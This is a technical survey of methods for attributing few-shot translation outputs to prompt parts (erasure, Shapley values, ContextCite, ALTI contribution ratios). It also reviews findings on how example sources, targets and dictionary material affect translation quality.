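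### Why the source sentence is different

Removing one of five examples from a prompt leaves the task unchanged, but removing the source sentence leaves the model nothing to translate. A translation such as "Where is the lift?" is then one of countless possible English sentences, so its probability will normally fall sharply, however much the model relies on the source relative to the examples. Replacing the source with another sentence has much the same problem, because the original translation is then wrong.

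Suppose the source scores 15 and the second example scores 2.3. The ratio of 6.5 compares losing the text to be translated with losing one aid to translating it, so it does not mean that the model relied on the source 6.5 times as much. Methods for attributing an answer to documents generally avoid this comparison. Cohen-Wang et al. and Liu et al. both remove sentences from the documents but never the question. For translation, the source's score is most useful when it is unexpectedly small, since a translation that stays likely without its source probably did not depend on it.

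Removing the target prefix causes a similar problem. Without "Where is the", the model would score "lift?" as the beginning of a translation, and the word would become improbable for grammatical reasons alone. Erasure scores are therefore comparable across the examples, but not across all twelve parts of a five-example prompt.

### What single removals miss

Suppose two examples both translate "Fahrstuhl" as "lift". The translation's log-probability is −1 with either or both of them and −5 with neither. Removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so each scores 0, although together they raise the log-probability by 4.

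In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) give a similar case in which two texts in a prompt contain the release date of a television series. They also describe the opposite case, in which a model needs both "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. Adding either text alone has little effect, but removing either one from the full prompt eliminates the effect of both.

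The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, takes all such combinations into account. It adds the parts to the prompt one at a time, records the change from each addition, and averages over every possible order. With $n$ parts and $v(R)$ as the log-probability when only the parts in $R$ are present, part $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\big].$$

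The two interchangeable examples can be added in two orders. In each order, the first example raises the log-probability from −5 to −1, a contribution of 4, and the second adds nothing. Each example is first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The two values add up to 4, the full difference between having both examples and having neither.

If the translation needed both examples, the Shapley values would be the same.

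| Log-probability with | Either example is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| neither example | −5 | −5 |
| one example | −1 | −5 |
| both examples | −1 | −1 |
| **Score from single removal** | 0 each | 4 each |
| **Shapley value** | 2 each | 2 each |

A Shapley value of 2 therefore does not show whether an example could be dropped. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for two identical AI models, which each get half the credit for a result although either could be dropped. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) treats such splitting as a fault and proposes a method that credits each part of a prompt only with what the rest of the prompt cannot supply. Two interchangeable examples get little credit under this method, as they do when examples are removed one at a time.

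The right score depends on its use. Someone deciding whether to delete one of the two examples needs the 0, while someone dividing the credit for the translation needs the 2. The choice matters for almost every few-shot translation prompt, because all the examples show the same task, and removing one example at a time will tend to measure only what that example alone provides, such as a rare word.

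### Removing many combinations

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many parts at once. In each run it keeps or deletes every part at random, with equal probability, and computes the probability $p$ of the original response. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability from the list of parts present:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the part's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes the weights of unimportant parts to exactly zero. This allows the method to work with few runs, because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

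A linear model fits the two interchangeable examples poorly. Fitting the log-probability directly, without LASSO's penalty, to the four possible combinations gives each example a weight of 2 and $b = -4$. The model then predicts −4 with neither example, −2 with one and 0 with both. The true values are −5, −1 and −1, so every prediction is off by 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such failures when many parts contain the same information, and they suggest holding out a few runs to check the fit.

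Adding a term for the product $v_1v_2$ would make the fit exact. The log-probability here equals $-5 + 4v_1 + 4v_2 - 4v_1v_2$, and the negative product term shows that the examples overlap. If both examples were necessary, the log-probability would be $-5 + 4v_1v_2$, with a positive product term.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions among hundreds of parts of the input. The researchers observed that when a large group of parts interacts, its smaller subgroups usually interact too. Decision trees are good at finding this pattern, so they fit trees to the model's outputs and extracted the interactions from them. This predicted the effect of new removals about 15% to 25% better than a linear model did. An earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 runs for 100 parts, and ProxySPEX was as accurate with about a tenth as many.

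### The number of model runs

The table counts runs for prompts with five and with a thousand examples, treating each example as one part.

| Method | Five examples | A thousand examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 6 | 1,001 |
| Exact Shapley values | 32 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | no saving | about 100,000 |
| ContextCite | at most 32 | about 50, if few examples matter |
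| ProxySPEX | at most 32 | about 20,000 to 80,000 |

Five examples have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so an experiment can run them all instead of approximating. Treating each example's source and target sides separately gives ten parts and 1,024 combinations, which is still feasible with a small model.

Exact Shapley values are impossible to compute for a thousand examples, so researchers average over a random sample of orders. The ContextCite figure is extrapolated from the 32 runs for 98 sentences. The number of runs it needs grows with $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of parts and $k$ is the number that matter. Going from 98 parts to 1,000 increases the logarithm by about half. But deleting a random half of a thousand examples still leaves about 500 that show the task, so these runs would provide almost no information about the value of showing the task. The ProxySPEX figure uses the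 range from Butler and colleagues' tests, 2 to 8 times $n \log_2 n$.

Liu and colleagues found several ways to speed up single removal. If the fifth example is missing, the model can reuse its stored results for the first four, which saves about half the computation across all removals. They also remove whole groups of parts first, then examine only the groups with large effects, and they use a small model to estimate the scores for a large one from the same family. In their question-answering tests with models of about 70 billion parameters, combinations of these methods were sometimes more than 300 times as fast as plain single removal. Grouping relies on a group's score being roughly the sum of its parts' scores. This is not true of the two interchangeable examples, which score 0 each but 4 as a pair.

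*DETAIL* (2024) avoids running the model repeatedly. It assumes that a model learns from the examples in its prompt roughly as a statistical regression learns from data, and uses the model's internal vectors to calculate how much each example influences the result. The tests used classification tasks with meaningless letters as labels, so the model had to learn from the examples, whereas in translation it can often rely on what it already knows.

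Erasure is limited mainly by computing time rather than by memory, which is the main limit for ALTI. Each erasure run is an ordinary pass through the model, so prompts can exceed the 400-token limit of the 2024 study.

### Signed effects and closed models

If an example has an erasure score of 2.3, the translation is a tenth as probable without it, which anyone can check by removing the example and recomputing the probability. An ALTI share does not imply any particular change in probability.

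The scores can also be negative. In their Captum example, Miglani and colleagues asked a model whether the review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" was positive or negative, after four labelled examples. Its answer, "Positive", was correct, but all four examples had negative Shapley values:

| Example in the prompt | Label | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The movie was ok, the actors weren't great | Negative | −0.04 |
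| I loved it, it was an amazing story! | Positive | −0.28 |
| Total waste of time!! | Negative | −0.21 |
| Won't recommend | Negative | −0.04 |

Captum scores a chosen output by its log-probability, so the total of −0.57 means the answer was only about 57% as probable with the examples as without them. Even the example with the same label lowered the answer's probability. Plain ALTI could not have shown this decrease. The result comes from a single prompt, so it does not show that examples generally reduce a model's confidence.

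Internal tracking needs the model's weights and activations, which companies do not release for closed models. Erasure needs only log-probabilities, as does the method of Wei and colleagues, which removes one unit at a time and fits a linear model to the results. But the interface must report log-probabilities for text the user supplies, not only for the words the model generates, because the model may generate different words after a removal.

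If a service returns only text, researchers can still compare new translations, as Wu and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. They can also use scores from an open model. In the *DETAIL* experiments, scores computed on Vicuna-7b helped improve ChatGPT's performance.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model on a closed model's prompts and responses. This model learns which prompt sentences and response sentences belong together, and a second network uses this to pick out the influential prompt sentences. After training, the method makes no further calls to the closed model. Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational, not causal. In a translation prompt, it might select an example only because the example resembles the output, even if removing it wouldn't change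 the output.

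## From token scores to contribution ratios

ALTI gives one number for every pair of input token and generated token. A 300-token prompt and a 25-token translation produce 7,500 numbers for the prompt alone. To get a contribution ratio, researchers add up the scores within each part of the prompt, average over the translation, and divide one part's average by another's. Each step involves a choice that can change the ratio. Erasure can skip the summing by removing a whole part at once, but dividing its scores raises the same problems.

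### From tokens to parts

Let $m_{t,j}$ be the fraction of the vector behind generated token $t$ that ALTI traces to input token $j$. Zaranis and colleagues first add up these fractions within each part $p$, then average over the $T$ generated tokens:

$$C_t(p) = \sum_{j \in p} m_{t,j}, \qquad C(p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t(p).$$

Suppose a source sentence of three tokens contributes 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15 to the first word of a two-word translation, and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20 to the second. The sums are 0.30 and 0.50, and the source sentence's contribution to the translation is their average, 0.40.

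The average gives every generated token the same weight, so it can hide a part of the prompt that matters for a single word. If the example about the broken lift contributes 0.50 to "lift" but only 0.05 to each of the other four tokens in "Where is the lift?", its contribution to the translation is 0.14.

ALTI's fractions add up to 1 for each generated token, so the contributions of the parts also add up to 1, provided every token belongs to a part. In a made-up illustration by Zaranis and colleagues, two examples contribute 0.30 and 0.14 and the source sentence 0.35, which leaves 0.21 for the target prefix. But a prompt also contains language labels such as "German:" and a marker for the beginning of the text. If an analysis leaves these out, the contributions no longer add up to 1. Dividing by their total gives each part's share:

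$$s(p) = \frac{C(p)}{\sum_q C(q)}.$$

For example, if the omitted tokens received 0.10 and the source sentence 0.27, the source has a share of 0.27/0.90 = 0.30.

### The contribution ratio

The contribution ratio compares a part with one chosen part $r$, the reference part:

$$R(p) = \frac{C(p)}{C(r)} = \frac{s(p)}{s(r)}.$$

The reference part always has a ratio of 1. In the made-up illustration, if the first example is the reference, the source sentence has a ratio of 0.35/0.30 = 1.17 and the second example 0.14/0.30 = 0.47. The total cancels out of each ratio, so leaving out the labels changes the shares but not the ratios.

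The best-known ratio for a few-shot translation comes from a failed translation by TOWER. The source sentence was about Marathon Plus tyres, but the model copied the translation from the first example, which was about two parks. The source sentence contributed only about 0.25 times as much as E1|SRC, the source side of that example. This is unusual for TOWER, because the source sentence contributes more on average than any part of the examples.

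A ratio of 0.25 does not show the source's absolute contribution, because the shares could be 0.05 and 0.20 or 0.10 and 0.40. Zaranis and colleagues describe the figure as a quarter of the first example's contribution, but the denominator includes only the example's source side. Including the target side would lower the ratio.

A reference part is also different from a baseline input, which is the altered prompt that erasure compares with the real one. Choosing a different baseline can change the scores and even their ranking. The reference part is used only to divide the finished scores, so choosing a new one multiplies every ratio in the prompt by the same number and doesn't require running the model again. A ratio of two erasure scores therefore involves both a baseline input and a reference part, while a ratio of two ALTI contributions involves only a reference part.

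### The choice of reference part

A part's ratio can change even if its share does not. Suppose the source sentence has a share of 0.20 in two models. If E1|SRC has a share of 0.20 in the first model and 0.40 in the second, the source's ratio falls from 1 to 0.5.

This could easily happen in a comparison of LLAMA-2 with TOWER, since the first examples contributed much more in LLAMA-2. The first examples also tended to score high regardless of their content. Zaranis and colleagues shuffled the examples, but in LLAMA-2 and TOWER-MONO, the first of the five still had the highest contribution in over 95% of the German-English prompts. When E1|SRC is the reference, a low ratio for the source may therefore be partly due to the first example's position.

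The average share of several parts is a steadier reference than the share of a single part. Suppose the source sides of the five examples have shares of 0.16, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05, and the source sentence has a share of 0.18. The ratio of the source sentence's share to the first example's is 1.1, and to the fifth's it is 3.6. Its ratio to the average of the five, 0.09, is 2.0, and that would stay the same if the five shares were reordered.

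E1|SRC works better for the tyre sentence than for most cases because TOWER copied the first example. Copying probably lowered the numerator and raised the denominator, and the ratio shows this contrast clearly. If a model copies the last example, E1|SRC may show little of the copying.

For a case like that, Zaranis and colleagues used a different reference. The source sentence was about where to find a Christmas roast near Lübeck, but TOWER copied the fifth example, about a bus from Lübeck to Wismar. In the figure for this case, 1 stands for the contribution of the translation itself (the target prefix). The colour scale ends at 1, so no other part should exceed the reference, which may be why they switched. A value of 0.25 in this figure would mean a quarter of the prefix's contribution, so readers can't compare its colours with those in the figure for the tyre sentence.

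### Percentages and scaling by the highest token

Expressing a part's contribution as a percentage of the whole input's total avoids having to choose a reference part. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, used ALTI+ on encoder-decoder systems that translate a sentence together with the five sentences before it. They studied pronouns such as "it", whose German translation depends on the gender of an earlier noun, the antecedent. They divided the total score of the antecedent's words by the total for the entire input.

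Their results show how much the denominator matters. One system read the context and the current sentence as a single sequence, and the other used separate encoders for the context. For English to German, the antecedent received 2.86% of the total in the first system and 0.07% in the second, a difference of about 40 times. The context as a whole received 78.09% in the first and 2.36% in the second, so the antecedent's share of the context's contribution was 3.7% and 3.0%. Most of the 40-fold difference therefore came from how much the context as a whole contributed.

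A part's share also depends on how many parts the prompt has. An equal share is 0.083 in a prompt with five examples, which has twelve parts, and 0.25 in a prompt with one example, which has four. A source share of 0.20 is therefore well above an equal share in the first prompt and below it in the second.

Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, instead divided every token's score by the highest score, so that the maximum was 1. They asked Qwen 2.5 72B to translate from English into four languages without giving people a gender that the source did not specify. The prompt contained a system message, a task definition, guidelines and four examples. They scored the tokens with a form of relevance propagation and took absolute values before dividing.

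On this scale, a token with a score of 0.5 contributes half as much as the strongest token in that prompt. One token with an extremely high raw score therefore lowers the scaled scores of all the others. Raw scores of 10, 2 and 1 become 1, 0.2 and 0.1, while raw scores of 2, 2 and 1 become 1, 1 and 0.5. The third token has the same raw score in both prompts, but its scaled score is five times as high in the second.

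To compare parts, Savoldi and colleagues counted how often each one appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Scaling does not affect this count because it keeps the tokens in the same order. The count shows which parts regularly contain important tokens, but not how much each part contributes in total. A part with fifty moderately important tokens may never appear, even if its total is the largest. When explaining the translation, they left out the source sentence because its tokens always scored highest and would have obscured the differences between the other parts. Their counts for the translation therefore cannot show how the source compares with the examples.

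| Number | Suitable comparison | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Share or percentage | parts of one prompt, or the same part across prompts with the same division into parts | depends on which tokens and parts count towards the total |
| Contribution ratio | parts of one prompt | across prompts or models, the reference part may change too |
| Score scaled by the highest token | tokens of one prompt | one extreme token lowers all the others |
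| Frequency in the top ten | how regularly parts contain leading tokens | does not measure amounts, and long parts have more chances |

These calculations don't make results from different attribution methods comparable. An ALTI share of 0.20 and an erasure share of 0.20 are both fractions of a total, but the totals measure different things.

### The length of the parts

Adding up token scores favours long parts. If every token contributes 0.01, a part with 30 tokens gets 0.30 and a part with 10 tokens gets 0.10, so the longer one appears three times as important.

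The context's 78% share in Mohammed and Niculae's first system is partly a result of its length. The context had five sentences, so each contributed less than 16% on average, while the current sentence contributed 22%.

Researchers have used several alternatives to the sum. Walker and Ewetz take the mean over all pairs of tokens to measure how one sentence influences another. Maka and colleagues take the maximum to check whether an attention head connects any token of an ambiguous phrase with any token of the phrase that helps resolve it. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) adds up the absolute scores in each segment of a model's written reasoning and adjusts the sum by the square root of the segment's length. These rules give very different ratios for the two parts above.

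| Rule | 30-token part | 10-token part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Sum divided by the square root of the length | 0.055 | 0.032 | 1.7 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The mean has the opposite weakness. Suppose an example target has three tokens, of which "lift" contributes 0.09 and the others nothing. The mean is 0.03. With six more tokens that score 0, the mean would fall to 0.01, even though "lift" contributed as much as before. The sum and the maximum would both stay at 0.09. The sum is better for measuring how much a whole part contributed, and the mean for measuring how much a typical token in it contributed.

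Sentence length explains little of the 0.25 ratio in the tyre case. The source sentence has 17 words and E1|SRC has 19, so dividing by the number of words raises the ratio only to about 0.28. An exact correction would use token counts, but these are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference between two German sentences of similar length.

The two sides of an example are harder to compare. LLAMA-2's tokenizer was trained mostly on English text, so German and Russian sentences usually have more tokens than their English translations. Summing the token scores therefore tends to give the German or Russian side a higher total, whether it is the source or the target.

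The target prefix starts out empty, so its average length over a 20-token translation is only 9.5 tokens. A 20-token source sentence is about twice as long as the average prefix, even though it is the same length as the finished translation. Zaranis and colleagues found that the prefix's contribution rises as it grows, so its average contribution also depends on the length of the translation.

### The order of averaging and dividing

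The order of adding and averaging does not affect $C(p)$, but the value of a ratio depends on whether the division comes before or after the averaging.

Suppose the source sentence and the reference part contribute 0.3 and 0.1 in one translation, and 0.1 and 0.3 in another. The source-to-reference ratios are 3 and 0.33, with a mean of 1.67. But both parts contribute 0.2 on average, so the ratio of the means is 1.

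The mean of the ratios is misleading here because the two parts' contributions are symmetric, yet the mean is 1.67 whichever part is the numerator, so each part seems to contribute more than the other. The reason is that a ratio of 3 is 2 above an even ratio of 1, while its inverse, 0.33, is only 0.67 below it. Very small denominators make the problem worse. A single translation with contributions of 0.3 and 0.001 has a ratio of 300, which is enough to dominate the mean for a hundred ordinary translations.

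The ratio of the means avoids this, but it gives more weight to translations in which the reference part contributed a lot. To count every translation equally, researchers can average the logarithms of the ratios and exponentiate the average. For the two translations above, this gives √(3 × 0.33) = 1, and swapping the parts gives the same result. This method does not work if any contribution is zero.

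The same choice between averaging before or after taking the ratio exists within a single translation. At the first generated word, the target prefix is empty and contributes nothing, so a ratio to its contribution is undefined. Averaging the contributions across words first gives a defined ratio for the translation as a whole.

When translations differ in length, the source's average share can depend on whether it is taken over translations or over tokens. Suppose the source has a share of 0.50 in a translation of 10 tokens and 0.20 in one of 40 tokens. Averaging over the two translations gives 0.35, which describes a typical translation. Averaging over all 50 tokens gives 0.26, which describes a typical generated token.

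### Negative scores

ALTI contributions are never negative, so the only risk to a ratio is a denominator at or near zero. Erasure, Shapley values and gradient methods can give negative scores, which may make a ratio meaningless.

| Source sentence | Reference part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | undefined |
| 4 | −0.5 | −8 |
| −4 | 0.5 | −8 |
| −4 | −0.5 | 8 |

A ratio of 8 can mean that both parts made the translation more probable or that both made it less probable. In the film-review prompt from the previous section, the first two examples had Shapley values of −0.04 and −0.28, so both made the answer less probable. The ratio of the second to the first is 7, which could be mistaken for strong support for the answer.

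Shares have the same weakness. If one part scores 4 and another −3, the total is 1, so the first part's share is 400%.

Absolute values remove negative numbers, but also the difference between raising and lowering a probability. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* gives a reason to accept this loss, since the opening segments of the reasoning often had negative totals even though they were usually important for understanding the problem. A second measure shows whether the token scores within a segment mostly share a sign or are mixed.

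The order of adding scores and taking absolute values also matters. If a part has two tokens with scores of 3 and −3, adding them first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 6. Savoldi and colleagues add up each input token's effects on all the words of the translation before taking the absolute value, so a token with a strong positive effect on one word and an equally strong negative effect on another can score 0.

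For signed scores, it is usually clearer to report the original values and leave out the ratio.

### What to report with a ratio

A published ratio should come with the attribution method (including any baseline input), the reference part, the raw shares and token counts of all parts, and the order of averaging and dividing. For example, an invented report on a single translation might use ALTI contributions, summed within parts and averaged over 24 generated tokens before division. If the source sentence has 22 tokens and a share of 0.08, and the reference part, E1|SRC, has 30 tokens and a share of 0.32, the ratio is 0.25. Readers can use the token counts to calculate the ratio per token, which is 0.34, and the other shares to switch to a different reference part.

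## What contributes most to a few-shot translation

On average, the source sentence contributed more to TOWER's translations than any part of the examples did. Within each example, the source side contributed more than the target side. Zaranis and colleagues found this difference between the two sides in all four of their models and all four translation directions, and it remained after they reshuffled the examples. This result conflicts with earlier experiments on other models, in which damaging the target sides reduced translation quality much more than damaging the source sides.

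The attribution findings all come from that one study, while more than one group has run the damage experiments.

### Translation direction and stages of generation

The source sentence and the source sides of the examples both contributed more to German-to-English translations than to English-to-German ones. Earlier studies of encoder-decoder systems also found that the source sentence contributes more to translations into English.

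The ranking of the parts also depended on the translation direction. When TOWER translated from German to English, every example source, even the fifth, contributed more than any example target. From English to German, the examples' sources and targets ranked in the order they appeared in the prompt. The first example's source came first, then its target, then the second example's source, and so on.

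Zaranis and colleagues also divided each translation into ten equal stages. The source sentence and the examples largely kept their ranking throughout. Only the target prefix moved up, because its contribution rose as it grew longer. The source sentence's contribution fell in the final stage. Voita and colleagues had seen similar trends in encoder-decoder systems.

ALTI contributions add up to 1 for every generated token, so a larger contribution from the prefix leaves less for the source and the examples. For example, if the prefix rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the other parts keep their proportions, a source sentence that contributed 0.36 falls to 0.28, although its ratio to every example is unchanged. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that the model relies less on the source for the last few tokens. A fall in the source's ratio to the examples would be better evidence of this than a fall in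 its contribution alone.

### What parallel training text changes

The examples, especially the first ones, contributed much more to LLAMA-2's translations than to those of TOWER or TOWERINSTRUCT. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that TOWER needs examples less because it learned to translate from parallel text during training, whereas LLAMA-2 has to learn the task from the prompt.

TOWER's additional monolingual text in several languages does not explain the change by itself. TOWER-MONO was trained on additional monolingual text but no parallel text, and its contributions were much closer to LLAMA-2's than to TOWER's.

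The comparison isolates the effect of replacing a third of the monolingual text with parallel text, but it does not show why parallel text has this effect. TOWER may rely less on examples because it translates better, or because it was trained on many sentences followed by their translations, which is also the pattern of a few-shot prompt.

The models also produced different translations. From English to German, TOWER had a BLEU score of 29.39 and TOWER-MONO 23.42. Some of the difference in contributions could come from the translations themselves. Computing the contributions to the same translation in both models would remove this effect.

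A smaller contribution from the examples also doesn't show that TOWER could translate as well without them. Testing that would require comparing how much translation quality each model loses when the examples are removed.

### Damaging one side of the examples

Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023), in *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, changed the examples in four ways and measured the quality of the resulting translations. Applied to the example about the broken lift, the changes would look like this:

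| Change | Source side | Target side |
|---|---|---|
| None | Der Fahrstuhl ist kaputt | The lift is broken |
| Jumbled source | kaputt Der ist Fahrstuhl | The lift is broken |
| Jumbled target | Der Fahrstuhl ist kaputt | lift broken The is |
| Reversed target | Der Fahrstuhl ist kaputt | broken is lift The |
| Shuffled targets | Der Fahrstuhl ist kaputt | The train is late |

They used 100 sentences for each of the four translation directions in the 2024 study, with one to eight examples per prompt. Most of the experiments used text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model. They scored the translations with COMET-QE, which estimates quality from the source and the translation, without a human reference translation. Because COMET-QE can reward a model for copying the source, they replaced any output in the source language with an empty translation.

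Jumbling the sources had little or no effect, while jumbling the targets reduced quality sharply. These are the English-to-German results for a later model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, including a second automatic measure:

| Examples | COMET-QE | COMET-KIWI |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 34.21 | 83.75 |
| Jumbled source | 35.20 | 83.94 |
| Jumbled target | 25.45 | 73.26 |

The same contrast appeared with text-davinci-002 in all four translation directions, and with the other GPT models tested from English to German. The harm from jumbled targets grew with the number of examples. Shuffling the targets among the examples also reduced quality, so the model used the pairing of source and target.

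Raunak and colleagues then tried the reverse, adding target-language text to a prompt without examples. From English to German, text-davinci-002 scored 32.29 on COMET-QE with no examples and 40.36 with four. Adding one random German sentence, with no English source, raised the no-example score to 36.10, almost half of the gain from four complete examples. When the model first generated its own German context, the score was 37.65.

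These gains were much less clear on BLEU, which rose only from 22.6 to 23.1 with the generated context. From English to Russian, BLEU fell from 19.8 to 18.8, although COMET-QE rose by more than five points. Models without examples sometimes answer in the wrong language. The added text made this much less common, so part of its value was to show which language to write in.

### Mixing, effect and damaged text

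Both results could be right, because ALTI estimates how information mixes in the model, while Raunak and colleagues measured an effect on quality. A model could take in a lot of information from the example sources without depending on their exact word order, and a little information from the example targets could determine the language of the whole translation.

Lasnier and colleagues provide some evidence that only a few attention heads carry such general information. They replaced the example targets either with correct translations into other languages or with unrelated sentences in the right language, then looked for heads whose normal output, when restored, made the correct next word more probable again. In Gemma-3-12B, only about five of 1,024 heads stood out for each kind of change, and the heads that mattered for the language were mostly different from those that mattered for the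 meaning.

Lasnier and colleagues also averaged the outputs of the most important heads over many few-shot prompts and added these averages as the model translated a sentence without examples or instructions. With about 1% of the heads for each of the two functions, the model translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. The averages contain little about any particular example, so a small part of the model's activity is enough to convey the task. Because the researchers did not change the example sources, their results do not show which side of an example contributes more.

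The two kinds of jumbling are also not equivalent. A jumbled source still contains "Fahrstuhl", and its translation still contains "lift", so the model can still find the useful word. ALTI might give the jumbled source as large a contribution as the intact one. The experiment therefore measures the value of word order in the source, and translation quality might drop much more if the whole source side were missing.

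A jumbled target gives the model a bad pattern to imitate. Raunak and colleagues found that jumbled or reversed targets could make translations much worse than having no examples. If jumbling only removed what the examples contribute, quality should not have fallen below the level without examples. The jumbled text must therefore cause some of the loss itself, so the total loss overstates how much an intact target contributes.

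Chitale, Gala and Dabre (2024), in *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation*, changed the source side more thoroughly by taking the example sources from another language while keeping the target language the same. For Czech-to-Russian translation, for instance, the examples might be from German, English or Hindi to Russian. With a few exceptions, this made little difference to quality. The example sources therefore seem to have a small effect even when none of their original words remain, although they still show that the target is a translation.

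### Differences between models

Chitale and colleagues also added errors, such as missing characters, wrongly split words and changed word order, to either the source or the target side of the examples. They tested six models of about 7 billion parameters, translating between English and either European or Indian languages. Errors on the target side generally did more harm, as in the GPT models, but BLOOMZ-7B and ALMA-7B were also sensitive to errors on the source side. ALMA is the closest of the six to TOWER because it is a translation model built on Llama 2.

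Llama 2 7B, the base of every model in the 2024 study, translated better when its examples contained errors than when they were clean, whether the errors were in the source sentences or their translations. Chitale and colleagues suggest that the errors act as regularisation, keeping the model from following the examples too closely.

The result for GPT models therefore does not hold for Llama 2, so differences between models may explain part of the conflict. But damaging the sources did not reduce Llama 2's translation quality, so the Llama 2 result does not support ALTI's ranking as a measure of effect either. It suggests that an example can contribute a lot of information without improving the translation.

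These experiments used different prompts and examples than the 2024 study did. A direct test would be to damage the source and target sides of the examples separately, prompt TOWER and LLAMA-2 with them, and measure both ALTI contributions and translation quality. If the jumbled sources kept their high contributions and quality stayed the same, the conflict would come from the two meanings of "contribution". If damaging the sources reduced quality more than damaging the targets, differences between the models would be the more likely explanation.

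### The number of tokens on each side

Summing token scores favours the German side of an example, which usually has more tokens. This may explain why the ranking changes with the translation direction. Zaranis and colleagues report only the summed contributions, so this explanation is an inference rather than their finding.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports that the Llama-3.1-70B tokenizer averages 2.12 tokens per German word and 1.39 per English word on a list of selected words. Because LLAMA-2 has a different tokenizer and the figures are for single words rather than sentences, they show only that German is likely to have more tokens than English.

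Suppose every German sentence in a prompt has 25 tokens and every English sentence has 20. In this invented example, the contribution per token is the same in both directions:

| Part | Per token | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example source | 0.0060 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| First example target | 0.0044 | 0.088 | 0.110 |
| Second example source | 0.0050 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
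| Second example target | 0.0036 | 0.072 | 0.090 |
| Third example source | 0.0040 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Third example target | 0.0028 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

All the sources outrank all the targets from German to English, while sources and targets alternate from English to German. The invented numbers reproduce both of TOWER's rankings, even though only the sentence lengths differ between the two directions.

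Length would also help to explain why source contributions are higher in translation into English, since the source side is then in German. It also fits the finding that the target prefix's contribution grew much more steeply from English to German than from German to English, because a German prefix gains more tokens over the course of a translation. Zaranis and colleagues suggest instead that the model relies more on the examples and the source when it translates a non-English text.

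When the model translates from English to German, however, the example sources contribute more than their targets even though they usually have fewer tokens, so length cannot explain the difference. In the invented example, the sources contribute more only because their tokens have higher scores. Position could be one reason, since each source comes before its target and earlier examples tend to score higher.

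For the same reason, length cannot explain the conflict with the damage experiments. The GPT-3.5 results above are for translation from English to German, the direction in which length should favour the targets.

Dividing each part's contribution by its number of tokens and comparing the rankings in the two translation directions would test whether length is responsible for the difference. If it is, the two per-token rankings should be much the same, as they are in the invented example. If all the sources still outrank all the targets from German to English but not from English to German, something else must be responsible. Zaranis and colleagues have released their code and results, so this comparison may not require much new computation.

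### Which material improves a translation

People writing prompts usually want to know what will improve the translation, regardless of how much of the information it contributes. Research on languages that barely appear in a model's training data helps answer this, because the prompt has to supply much of the vocabulary.

In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate 337 sentences into English from Manchu, a critically endangered language of northeast China. They added one kind of material to the prompt at a time, keeping the best version of each before trying the next. SBERT, the second score in the table, measures how close in meaning the output is to a human translation.

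| Prompt | BLEU | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 3.44 | 34.21 |
| With words split into stems and suffixes | 3.10 | 33.49 |
| With dictionary entries as well | 7.55 | 61.07 |
| With ten random parallel examples as well | 7.66 | 60.85 |
| With ten similar parallel examples instead | 8.84 | 61.35 |
| With detailed grammar excerpts and their examples as well | 8.90 | 60.40 |
| With instructions to analyse words and syntax first as well | 8.49 | 59.01 |

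The dictionary helped most, and similar examples helped more than random ones. Grammar made little difference, and asking for an analysis first made the translations worse.

The examples came after the dictionary, so their gain includes only what the dictionary had not already provided.

Pei and colleagues tested whether the models were using the prompt or what they already knew of Manchu. They replaced the Manchu letters according to a fixed rule, which turned "amban" into "encep", and applied the same rule to the dictionary and examples. Most models did only slightly worse, so they were mainly using the material in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drop, and it may have seen more Manchu in training.

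In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) examined a grammar book for Kalamang, a language models have hardly seen in training. They separated the book's parallel examples, including translated words and phrases, from its explanations. The table gives Gemini 1.5 Flash's chrF++ scores, which measure overlap in characters and words with a human translation.

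| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Parallel examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |

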